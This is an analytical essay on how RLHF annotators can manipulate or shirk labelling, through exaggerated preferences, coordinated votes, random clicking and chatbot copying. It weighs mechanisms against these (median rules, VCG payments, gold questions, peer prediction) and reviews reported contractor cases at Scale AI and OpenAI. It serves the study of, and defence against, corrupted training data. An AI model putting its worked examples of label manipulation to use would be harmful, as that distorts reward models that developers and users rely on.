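Ten annotators value only accuracy, and an eleventh values only mentions of his own product, each at 1 point per unit. Nobody values bullet points. Answer A has 0.99 units of accuracy and nothing else. Answer B has no accuracy, 0.1 units of product mention and 0.995 units of bullet points. With honest labels, A has a total reward of 9.9 and B has 0.1. The method accepts weights of up to 10 points per unit, so the eleventh annotator labels as though he valued bullet points at 10 and nothing else. B's total now appears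 to be 9.95, slightly higher than A's, so the developer chooses B and the true total reward falls by 99%.

He exaggerates in his labels by choosing the bulleted answer almost every time. The other ten have mild preferences, so they choose an answer with one more unit of accuracy only 73% of the time.

The lie works because those preferences are mild. If each of the ten valued accuracy at the maximum of 10, A would have a total of 99, which the eleventh annotator could not overturn. His power comes from the difference between an ordinary preference and the strongest one the rule accepts. A lower maximum would reduce that power, but it would also underweight people who really feel strongly.

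### Why a strategyproof rule can be costly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a limit on strategyproof methods, under which no annotator can profit by lying. With k annotators, any such method's worst-case loss in true value is at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where the best policy is worth about 1. In that case, the method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 2.5% with 40 annotators, even with unlimited labels.

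The proof turns a training problem into an election. Each possible answer is a candidate with its own feature, so annotators can rank the answers in any order. An annotator's favorite is worth 1 to him, his second choice almost 1, and every other answer almost 0. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule that picks the same answers.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that few voting rules prevent voters from gaining by lying. If such a rule involves no chance and can elect at least three candidates, it must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins. Suppose one of five annotators is the dictator, and his favorite is worth 1 to him and almost nothing to the others, for an average of about 0.2. The other four share a favorite that is his second choice and has an average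 value of almost 1. The dictatorship therefore loses almost 0.8, or (k − 1)/k with k annotators. A rule that can elect only two candidates does no better, because everyone may consider both worthless.

Randomizing the rule does not avoid this result. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof randomized rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two candidates. Suppose each of k annotators has a favorite, worth 1 to them, that nobody else wants, and all of them share a second choice worth almost as much. A randomly chosen dictator picks their own favorite, so the average value across annotators is only about 1/k. With enough candidates, the two-candidate rules rarely pick the shared second choice either.

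In the worst case, then, the rule cannot safely choose a compromise, because it would have to rely on evidence about strength of preference that annotators could fake. How often real annotators disagree in this way is an empirical question. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that a neural network trained to act as a voting rule is still subject to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. They also warn against applying voting theorems to RLHF carelessly. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can give a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more labels.

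### The pessimistic median

The theorem applies when annotators may rank the answers in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore restrict the problem by assuming that the average features a policy can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. The developer can then set each average anywhere in its range without affecting the others.

Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each annotator's feature weights by maximum likelihood and builds a confidence set around each estimate. For every combination of weights in these sets, it takes the median weight for each feature separately. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward over these medians. With exact estimates, the policy sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, so every feature becomes a yes-or-no vote. Exaggerating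 does not help, for the same reason that reporting 3.1 did not help the fifth annotator. The eleventh annotator's claim about bullet points would also fail, because the median weight for that feature would stay 0.

The median loses this protection when features conflict, as real ones often do. In the earlier example of answers A and B, three annotators might have weights on detail and readability of (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.2). The median weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which favor A, the answer with the higher total welfare. The first annotator slightly prefers B. If he reports a weight of 0 on readability, the median weight on readability falls to 0.2 and B wins. He gains 0.05, while total welfare falls from 1.85 to about 1.58.

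Even with a hyperrectangle, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. For d features and n labels per annotator, an annotator can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) from lying, ignoring logarithms, where κ measures his data's coverage of every policy that could result. Guarantees in offline reinforcement learning usually need coverage of only the best policy, but this one needs coverage of every policy a lying annotator could bring about, so that his gain from each is bounded.

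The second bound concerns true-value loss. If annotators report honestly, or follow a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, the loss is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n) × coverage of the best policy.

Because of the k√(d/n) term, the bound is small only when each annotator supplies a very large number of labels. With 10 features, and with coverage and all constants set to 1, √(d/k) falls to 0.1 at 1,000 annotators, but k√(d/n) then falls to 0.1 only if each annotator supplies a billion labels. The method may do better in practice, since the general lower limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues give is only of order √(d/n).

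The √(d/k) term is the distance between the median and the average. It shrinks with more annotators only if the two agree in the population, which they do when preferences are spread symmetrically but not when they are skewed. In the Pell Grant example, the median student loses 1 unit from the information while the average student gains 1.2, however many students take part. Like the Borda count, the median rule would leave the information out, because a rule that ignores exaggeration also ignores people who really have more at stake.

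### When pooled labels already reward honesty

More recent work suggests that ordinary RLHF sometimes gives annotators no reason to lie. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, model a system that chooses between two options with the probabilities implied by its fitted scores. If the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, its effect on everyone's welfare is the same as if it picked a random annotator for each question and copied his choice. An annotator then does best by always choosing the option he prefers, and if everyone labels this way, pooled RLHF is strategyproof. If annotators are unsure and sometimes choose the option they like less, each can gain by labelling more decisively, without misstating which option he prefers.

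The Borda example gives a different result because the developer uses the scores differently. The false labels lowered A's total from 1.6 to 1.2 and left B's at 1.4. Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, B would win as often as before, and the only change would be that C replaced A in some replies, which the liars like less. In the Borda example, the lie helps the liars because the developer then trains the policy to give the answer with the highest score. The incentive to lie therefore depends both on how the developer combines the labels and on how she optimises the model.

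When every annotator labels the same mix of questions, the rule is a random dictatorship, in which each reply follows the wishes of one annotator drawn at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a rule can lose almost all achievable welfare. In their worst case, as in the Pell Grant example, a small group cares a great deal and a majority mildly disagrees.

To see how much welfare the random dictatorship loses, they estimated individual preferences from choices that people had made about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. In all four datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare. For kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in strength. For trolley problems and chatbot replies, they disagreed about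 direction too, but no small group had the intense preferences that produce the worst case. Some chatbot annotators still ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random. The study measured the welfare lost under a strategyproof rule and did not test whether anyone would lie under a different one.

### Charging groups for their influence

A developer who can charge the people who shape the model can maximise total welfare and still make honest reporting their best strategy. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that trains one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider maximises total reported reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without charges, almost any group can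 gain by lying. A group that values every answer, but some more than others, gains by understating the value of the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report.

Sun and colleagues remove this gain with a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which charges each participant for the harm its presence causes the others. In the example of the two annotators who differed over detail and readability, if annotator 1 is honest, the developer chooses A. She would also choose A for annotator 2 alone, so annotator 1 pays nothing and keeps 0.5. If he lies and gets B, annotator 2 loses 0.5, and annotator 1 must pay that amount, which leaves him with 0.25. Sun and colleagues show that, for the usual KL penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal differs from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

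They tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta, with two simulated groups. In the first task, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted humor. In the second, the groups differed over the quality and faithfulness of summaries. To save computation, the provider chose from a fixed set of blended models. A group could overstate its size or subtract part of its rival's reward model from its own. Both lies gave the group a model it liked better when there were no charges, but honesty gave the best result in every setting once charges were added.

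Calculating exact charges takes a lot of computation, since the provider has to train an extra model for each group to find out what it would have done without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these extra runs early, which keeps the incentive to be honest but may leave the provider owing some groups money. The scheme suits customers who share the cost of a model, but in ordinary RLHF the developer pays the annotators, and users who give a thumbs up or down pay nothing for their influence.

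### Giving accurate annotators more weight

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) avoids payments by changing how much each annotator's reports count. In each round, annotators report the probability that one answer is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average of their reports. It later learns from customers which answer they preferred, and multiplies each annotator's weight by (1 − αL), where L is the annotator's average squared error and α sets how quickly weights change.

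An annotator who wants to keep as much weight as possible should report what he believes. If he thinks customers will prefer A with probability 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, while an exaggerated report of 1 has 0.30. After 100 rounds with five annotators and the α that Hao and Duan recommend, an annotator with an average squared error of 0.1 has about 11 times the weight of one with 0.3. Over T rounds, the system's total error exceeds the best annotator's by order √T, so the average excess per round goes to zero, which doesn't happen with equal weights.

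Hao and Duan find that the median is not truthful in their setting. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because their annotators want the system to select their report, so under the median they all report the same number, whether or not they believe it. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real annotators care about the resulting policy. Such an annotator could build up weight by reporting honestly on most topics, then use it to push his views on one.

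The true objective is also different here, since Hao and Duan judge labels by what customers later prefer. Their method therefore gives less weight to an annotator who honestly reports an unusual taste. The method needs this later evidence in every round, and so far it has had only a limited test, in simulations where Hao and Duan generated both the annotators' preferences and the customers' verdicts at random.

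### Motive, knowledge and influence

To steer a model, an annotator has to care about the result, know roughly how their labels affect it, and have enough influence to change it. One annotator among thousands may meet none of these conditions.

An annotator's influence shrinks quickly as the number of annotators grows. If 2,387 people set the level of caution by averaging, and the others average 0.46, one person would have to report about 1,050 to raise the result to 0.9. If reports must lie between 0 and 1, that person can move the result by less than 0.0005. An annotator has more influence on rare topics, where the developer may have labels from only a few people, and in a workforce as small as InstructGPT's.

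A lie can also backfire if the liar misjudges what others will do. Suppose 45% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another 45% rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 10% put C first. If both large groups falsely rank their rival's favorite last, C gets the highest Borda total, although 90% of annotators like it least. Some lies, such as overstating the size of a group, require no information about anyone else.

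For hired annotators, the weakest premise is perhaps that they have a motive to steer the model. A contractor who will never use the chatbot has little reason to care which answer wins, and may care more about finishing quickly. Developers also may not regard annotators as voters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "evidence" model, under which developers should choose annotators for their knowledge or judgement and may exclude those who lack it. On this view, a false label is bad evidence about the right answer, and the annotators' average welfare is the wrong standard for the chatbot.

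The best reply to these doubts is that annotators can organise. A company, a campaign or an online community may care about the model's answers, learn how the system uses feedback and supply many labels. On a platform with free accounts, a group can overstate its size by opening more of them. When opinion is closely divided, a small bloc can change the result. If 52% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 48% rank them B, A, C, then just over 4% of all annotators can put B first by falsely reporting that they prefer C to A, which means falsifying only about 1.3% of the labels.

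Guarantees against a single liar do not always hold against a group. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, two groups can exaggerate the same wish so strongly that removing either one leaves the outcome unchanged, so neither pays for it. Groups can also manipulate the median when there are several features. Suppose a developer turns each of two features on if its median reported weight is positive and off if it is negative, and turning a feature off reverses its effect on each person's welfare. Three annotators have weights of (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−5, −5). With honest reports, both medians are −1, so both features stay off and total welfare is 6. If the first two annotators agree to claim that they want both features, both medians become positive. Each of the two goes from −2 to 2, and total welfare falls to −6. The rule is still strategyproof, because strategyproofness requires only that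 no annotator can gain by lying alone. An and Du list robustness against coalitions of realistic size and knowledge among the field's open problems.

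## Annotators who are paid by the task and save effort

An annotator who doesn't want to steer the model still saves time on every comparison he doesn't read. If judging two long answers takes effort he values at $0.50, guessing immediately saves him that effort, regardless of what other annotators do or how the developer combines the labels.

On the labour-contract view, most dishonest labels come from people who are indifferent to the model and respond to pay, speed targets and the chance of getting caught. This view fits how developers buy labels, since annotators are paid workers in managed production systems, often crowdworkers or contractors (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). But the evidence that such indifferent workers produce most dishonest labels is indirect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference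 datasets, but this kind of noise can include honest disagreement, and the paper attributes it to exhaustion and lack of expertise as well as saved effort.

The true objective in this account is the standard the buyer asked for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls this the "extension" model, because annotators extend the judgement of the people who commissioned the labels. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and applied a soft cut-off to applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An honest applicant with unusual tastes can fail this screen, which matters if the goal is the average welfare of all annotators but not if it is to meet the buyer's standard.

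### The price of honest work

Suppose an honest judgement costs the annotator c in effort. The buyer mixes in hidden test items, which are comparisons whose right answer she already knows, at a rate a. Failing one costs the annotator L in future work, because she stops sending him tasks. If honest annotators always pass and guessers fail with probability f, guessing saves c per comparison and loses a · f · L on average. Honesty pays when

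a ≥ c / (f · L).

With c = $0.50, L = $40 and guessers failing half the test items, honest work becomes worthwhile once a, the share of comparisons that are tests, reaches 2.5%, or one in 40. If the annotator instead pastes each comparison into an AI tool that passes 90% of the test items, f is 0.1 and a must reach 12.5%. Test items produce no new labels, so the buyer then spends an eighth of her annotation budget on checking. If the tool passed 98.75% of the test items, every comparison would have to be a test.

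The buyer could raise the penalty instead. At a test rate of 2.5%, L has to be $40 to deter guessing, $200 to deter the use of a tool that passes 90% of the test items, and $2,000 for a tool that passes 99%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) discusses the same problem with pay for accuracy, which becomes prohibitively expensive as AI improves and workers can rely on its suggestions. L also cannot exceed what the annotator expects to earn later. For someone who plans to work a single afternoon, it might be $5, and the buyer would then have to test a fifth of comparisons to deter guessing and all of them to deter the use of the 90% tool. A deposit would raise L for newcomers. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme of this kind for people who audit AI reasoning, and prove that under its rules honest auditors profit and malicious ones lose money.

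Some comparisons also take more effort than others. At a test rate of 2.5%, guessing costs the annotator $0.50 on average, so he will read short answers if he values the effort at less than $0.50, and guess on long technical ones. His bad labels will then be concentrated on the hardest prompts, even though he doesn't want to change the model's answers to them. A buyer who sets one test rate for the average task will get honest labels on the easy prompts but not on the hard ones, where she needs them more.

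The formula also assumes that honest annotators never fail a test. If the test items were ordinary comparisons, honest annotators might fail 27% of them, the rate at which InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with each other. Guessers would still fail half, so the gap in failure rates that deters guessing would shrink from 50 percentage points to 23, and the required test rate would rise to 5.4%. Each honest judgement would then carry an expected loss of $0.59, more than the cost of the effort it took, and the buyer would have to raise the fee to keep honest annotators.

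### Choosing the test items

Test items therefore need clear answers. They also need to look like the other comparisons, since an annotator who can recognise the test items will work on those and guess on the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive both requirements from a model of effort and pay. To find such items cheaply, they use an existing reward model and pick the comparisons where its predictions are most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they checked, the reward model matched the recorded label for over 90% of the comparisons in the most confident tenth of its predictions.

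They tried this on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were test items, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both test items right. The test items looked like all the others for 45 people, while for the other 45 they included an added sentence with the answer to select.

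| Type of test item | Accuracy on the other seven, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven, people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Ordinary-looking items separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, by 11 points rather than 7. But 11 points is less than one comparison in seven, and with 45 people in each group, the difference between the two gaps may well be due to chance. The added instruction sometimes pointed to the more harmful answer, so a person could fail by applying the safety standard. All nine comparisons had fairly clear answers, which ordinary preference data often lacks. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the trial measured how well test items identify careful people, not whether a bonus makes people more careful.

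Selecting items by a reward model's confidence also works less well when annotators use AI tools, because items on which one model is nearly certain are likely to be easy for another. As a result, f may be close to zero for anyone who copies a chatbot's answers. Items that experts know chatbots get wrong would deter copying better, but they cost more to find.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to test, without an answer key, whether unvetted users choose carefully. A developer who knows that one of two models is better overall shows users answers from both, and treats a preference for the better model's answers as a sign of care. A chatbot would probably pass this test too, and a user who sincerely likes the weaker model's style would look careless.

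### Repeated items and bonus contracts

A buyer without clear test items can have an expert relabel some of the comparisons, but this is slow because honest people also disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues model an annotator who judges some comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Guessing on a fifth of the comparisons has the same effect as reversing one label in ten, and lowers agreement with the expert only from about 73% to 68%. To tell such a guesser from a careful annotator with a 5% risk of error each way, the expert has to relabel about 1,100 comparisons. For three of four real datasets, the team finds that even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 relabelled comparisons. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the buyer might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

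Their alternative is to show an annotator some comparisons twice. In one simulation, they assume that a careful annotator repeats his choice 99% of the time. An annotator who guesses some of the time would then repeat his choice 89% of the time, and about 60 repeated items are enough to distinguish the two. The check also works for annotators with unusual tastes, since it compares each annotator only with himself.

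Repeating a comparison to check an annotator's consistency catches only people who click at random. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer never contradicts himself, so he appears more careful than an honest colleague who wavers on close calls. One who always clicks the left-hand answer also passes, unless the buyer swaps the two answers the second time. Swapping doesn't catch annotators who follow the length rule or use a chatbot that gives consistent verdicts. If the buyer pays for consistency, she may even lead honest annotators to adopt a rule.

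The form of payment also matters. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone above a pass mark, while a linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. In both papers annotators dislike risk, so the buyer has to pay them extra when their payment depends partly on luck. More checks reduce the role of luck, but under a binary contract the annotator responds by lowering his effort to just safely above what the pass mark requires. As a result, the buyer's shortfall relative to observing effort directly shrinks only as 1/√(n log n) for n checks, compared with 1/n under a linear contract. Going from 100 checks to 400 reduces the shortfall to about 44% of its former size under a binary contract and to 25% under a linear one.

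According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, the bonus's pass mark gives the buyer clearer control over how much effort annotators put in. The comparison between the contracts rests on theory and simulation. It also assumes that the check measures effort, but an annotator who takes a consistent shortcut earns full pay under either contract.

### Paying for agreement with other annotators

When no answer key exists, the buyer can check annotators' answers against each other. Paying annotators whenever they agree fails because they can all give the same answer to every task and still get paid, as *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes. Peer prediction tries to pay only for agreement that annotators could not reach without looking at the task.

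*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a payment rule for preference labels. Suppose Ana compares answers A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Carl compares C and A. If Ana finds A better than B, she has reason to think that A is strong and B is weak, so she should expect Ben to prefer C to B more often than Carl prefers C to A. Two people's choices match if both picked the first answer named in their pair or both picked the second. Ana is paid 2 if her choice matches only Ben's, −2 if it matches only Carl's, and 0 otherwise.

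If answers A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, −1 and 0, honest annotators earn an average of 0.33 per comparison across the three roles. The average is 0 if everyone clicks at random or everyone picks the first answer named. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is each person's best response to honest peers. Honesty also pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same rule to turn their preference into a report. The only other such equilibrium that pays equally well is the one in which everyone reports the reverse of their preference. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that a large class of such schemes cannot make honesty pay more than this kind of coordinated relabelling.

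Chen and colleagues tested the payments on real preferences, using rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people chosen to be fairly similar in age, sex and region. Over 75% of people would have received a positive payment on average with the real rankings, compared with about half if random answers had replaced them. These were calculations on an existing dataset, so they do not show how people behave when such a scheme sets their pay. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) discusses a laboratory experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. However, the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

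Effort is a problem for the sushi scheme too, because its theory leaves effort out. In the example with answers A, B and C, each unit of payment must be worth about $1.50 to cover $0.50 of effort. If the three scores were a quarter as far apart, honest work would earn 0.03 units, and each unit would have to be worth over $16. The incentive is weakest on close comparisons, which take the most care. The scheme also assumes that annotators have similar tastes. Chen and colleagues point out that someone whose peers have the opposite preferences may earn more by misreporting.

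Collusion defeats the scheme more completely. If all three annotators choose the longer answer, their average payment is 0.67, twice what they would earn by honest work, and they don't have to read anything. The payment in effect rewards choices that fit into a single ranking. Choices based on length always fit, but honest opinions from different people sometimes form a cycle, with A preferred to C, C to B and B to A. The theorem does not rule out this collusion because it covers only strategies based on annotators' preferences, not on a second signal such as length.

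*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) finds the same weakness in several earlier schemes. If annotators can all observe a low-quality signal with little effort, they may all earn more by coordinating on it than by reporting truthfully. To make honest effort the best-paid equilibrium, these schemes need at least as many spot checks as a scheme that uses spot checks alone. Trusted labels are therefore hard to avoid, and *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) claims that collusion is impossible to detect without them.

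A shared AI tool makes this collusion easy, because annotators who paste comparisons into the same chatbot give matching answers without coordinating. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) treats such copying as collusion and tries to correct peer prediction for it. The buyer obtains the chatbot's labels and scores only the agreement between annotators that those labels do not explain. This leaves no agreement to score between two people who copy the chatbot, but may leave some between two careful people, because they depart from the chatbot on the same comparisons. The method identified low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets. Its guarantee holds under stated conditions, and if annotators all copy a tool whose labels the buyer lacks, their agreement may still look like the result of careful work.

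### What each shortcut teaches the reward model

Clicking at random has the same effect as randomly flipping labels at half the rate, so it shrinks the margins between answers but leaves their order unchanged. Always clicking the left-hand answer has the same effect, as long as the buyer randomises which answer appears on the left.

Careless labels may not be random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets were skewed in particular directions. When they removed the annotators who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistency does not prove laziness. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion,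 and a bonus or penalty would not give them one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the related but untested possibility that working conditions shift what many annotators reward in the same direction, even when they work independently.

A rule such as "choose the longer answer" adds a false feature to the reward. The table compares two ways in which a fifth of the labels might go wrong, assuming that honest annotators care only about quality. Each entry is the longer answer's Bradley-Terry score minus the shorter answer's.

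| True lead of the longer answer | Fitted lead, 20% click at random | Fitted lead, 20% choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| −0.4 | −0.32 | 0.08 |
| −1 | −0.78 | −0.34 |

With the length rule, the longer of two equally good answers scores 0.41 higher, and a shorter answer loses unless it is truly better by more than 0.51. Careful annotators may also like fuller answers, so a real reward model that favors longer answers is not proof of shirking. The buyer can test for the shortcut with items on which the shorter answer is clearly right. An annotator who follows the rule fails all of them, so in the earlier example a test rate of 1.25% would be enough to deter him, at least until annotators notice the pattern.

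When annotators copy a chatbot's choices, its preferences enter the data. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the resulting bias as any difference between the AI's preference probabilities and those of people. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges favor longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers from their own model family. It also compares AI preferences with real user engagement on online platforms, and finds that AI judges can be consistent with each other and still fail to match what users respond to. The judges may give too much weight to explicit logical presentation.

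*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowdworkers used language models on a summarisation task. Suppose 40% of preference labels, near the middle of that range, come from a chatbot. If people are evenly split between a plain answer and one that explains its reasoning, and the chatbot picks the second 90% of the time, the second answer wins 66% of the labels. Its reward is then 0.66 higher than the plain answer's, even though people had no overall preference between them.

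The buyer would not detect the copying from agreement statistics. If honest annotators agree with each other 73% of the time and with the chatbot equally often, and the chatbot gives all the copyists the same verdicts, overall agreement rises to 77%.

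## Documented gaming by paid annotators and public raters

Most of the public evidence about paid annotators concerns low effort. Contractors have submitted nonsense, clicked at random or given the work to a chatbot, but one anonymous contractor describes choosing bad answers on purpose. Researchers have simulated attacks on public voting and found that a few hundred or a few thousand false votes could change a ranking, but their studies document no real attack.

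### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers and relies on contractors who work through its platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. In 2025, just after Meta bought 49% of the company for $14 billion, the business magazine *Inc.* published an investigation by Sam Blum into Bulba Experts, a Scale program that helped train Google's AI systems. Landymore, who covered the investigation for the news site Futurism in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, reports that the program was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields.

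According to internal documents obtained by *Inc.*, contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents define spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid because reviewers could not catch them all. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location. A former queue manager, who approved contributors' work, said that nobody verified the degrees clients asked for, and that Scale's staffing team once added 800 spammers to the manager's team.

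The spammers fit the description of low-effort annotators. Former contractors talk about the money, and none suggests that the spammers cared how Google's models turned out. Bans did not deter them because they could easily return. In the earlier example, where getting caught cost the annotator $40 in future work, testing one comparison in 40 was enough to deter guessing. If a banned worker can open a new account with a dollar's worth of effort, every comparison would have to be a test.

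Scale told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before delivery to customers. That reply does not contradict the contractors, who described what people submitted rather than what Google received. Suppose a fifth of all submissions were spam. If reviewers removed 90% of it, spam would make up 2.4% of the delivered data, but if they removed only half, it would make up 11%. Neither Scale nor Google has published the figures needed to choose between these cases. *AI Management* (2025), a blog commentary, reproduces a passage from *Inc.* that only raises the question of whether spam degraded Google's data. Landymore speculates that it might explain Google's poor AI search summaries, but cites no test of a model to support the idea.

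The documents also cover written work in more detail than choices between answers. A reviewer can recognize a gibberish paragraph but can't tell a careless click from a careful one, so reviewers who removed every nonsensical explanation could still have let through bad preference labels from the same people.

Scale's efforts to stop the spam were crude. In memos and guidelines, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This excludes honest annotators along with dishonest ones and changes whose preferences the labels represent. Supervisors were also advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program that tries to recognise text written by ChatGPT. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Scale had left internal files open to anyone with the link, including lists of workers suspected of cheating and of workers banned by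 mistake.

### Contractors who hand the work to a chatbot

In the best-known study of AI use by annotators, published in 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used AI for a summarisation task. In a follow-up the same year, Veselovsky and a larger team estimated about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to copy and paste reduced the figure by about half. Both studies measured writing, where a chatbot saves more effort than it does in choosing between two answers, so the share for preference labels could be lower. It could also be higher by now, since chatbots have become better and more familiar.

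*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. According to one document, some projects had more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the contractors interviewed said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that it happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job.

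Two of the interviewees worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. Mercor replied that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Mercor thus agreed with the contractors that the problem exists, but did not say how many people it had removed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the 404 Media report. Nobody in either account measured whether the copied work changed a model.

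Both articles mention model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text get worse. That worry applies less to preference labels, because a contractor who asks a chatbot to choose between two replies substitutes the chatbot's preference for his own but adds no synthetic text to the training data.

The methods for catching AI use are better suited to finding copied text than copied choices. The guidelines that Cox obtained tell reviewers not to use detection software because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and very fast completion. An annotator who lets a chatbot choose the winner but writes his own comment leaves only fast completion as a sign, and he can avoid that by waiting. The dismissals therefore probably undercount copied choices more than copied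 text.

Good pay may not deter contractors from using chatbots. International Business Times mentions reported rates above $50 an hour for some assignments on Project Lily, in which contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. Someone who loses 40 hours of work at that rate loses $2,000, which in the earlier example was enough to deter the use of a tool that passes 99% of tests. But expert tasks also take longer, so a chatbot may save more time on each one. If it saves ten minutes, that time is worth over $8, and more than 40% of the tasks would have to be tests to deter its use.

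### A contractor who chose the worst answer

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random or purposely picked the worst output. In the rest of the quotation, published by International Business Times, the contractor doubts that this makes much difference among hundreds of other raters but adds that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

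This is the clearest report of an adversarial annotator among the company cases, but it rests on one anonymous person's account. Neither article names the companies or projects, so no company could respond to the claim, and neither describes a check of the contractor's labels. The contractor also admits to clicking at random, which is low-effort annotation. The terms strategic, low-effort and adversarial therefore apply better to labels than to people, since one worker can produce two kinds.

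The contractor's doubt about having any effect is reasonable if the developer pools everyone's labels. Suppose 300 people do equal shares of the work, and honest annotators choose answer A over a somewhat worse answer B 73.1% of the time. If one of the 300 picks B half the time and clicks at random otherwise, that person chooses A 25% of the time. A's overall share then falls from 73.1% to 72.9%, and its fitted lead falls from 1 to 0.99. If that person were instead one of three annotators on a specialised topic, A's share would fall to 57% and its lead to about 0.28.

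Sabotage of this kind should also be easier to catch than laziness, because this contractor would fail three quarters of hidden test items with clear answers, while someone guessing would fail half. If the account is accurate and the contractor kept working for several companies, those companies may have used few such tests, or the contractor may have recognised the test items and answered them properly.

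### How many false votes could move a model on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects votes from public raters, who have no employer. Anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, after which the site reveals the models' names. It ranks models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all the votes. A false vote directly distorts the ranking, but it affects a training objective only if a developer fits a reward model to the votes or uses the ranking to decide which version of a model to keep.

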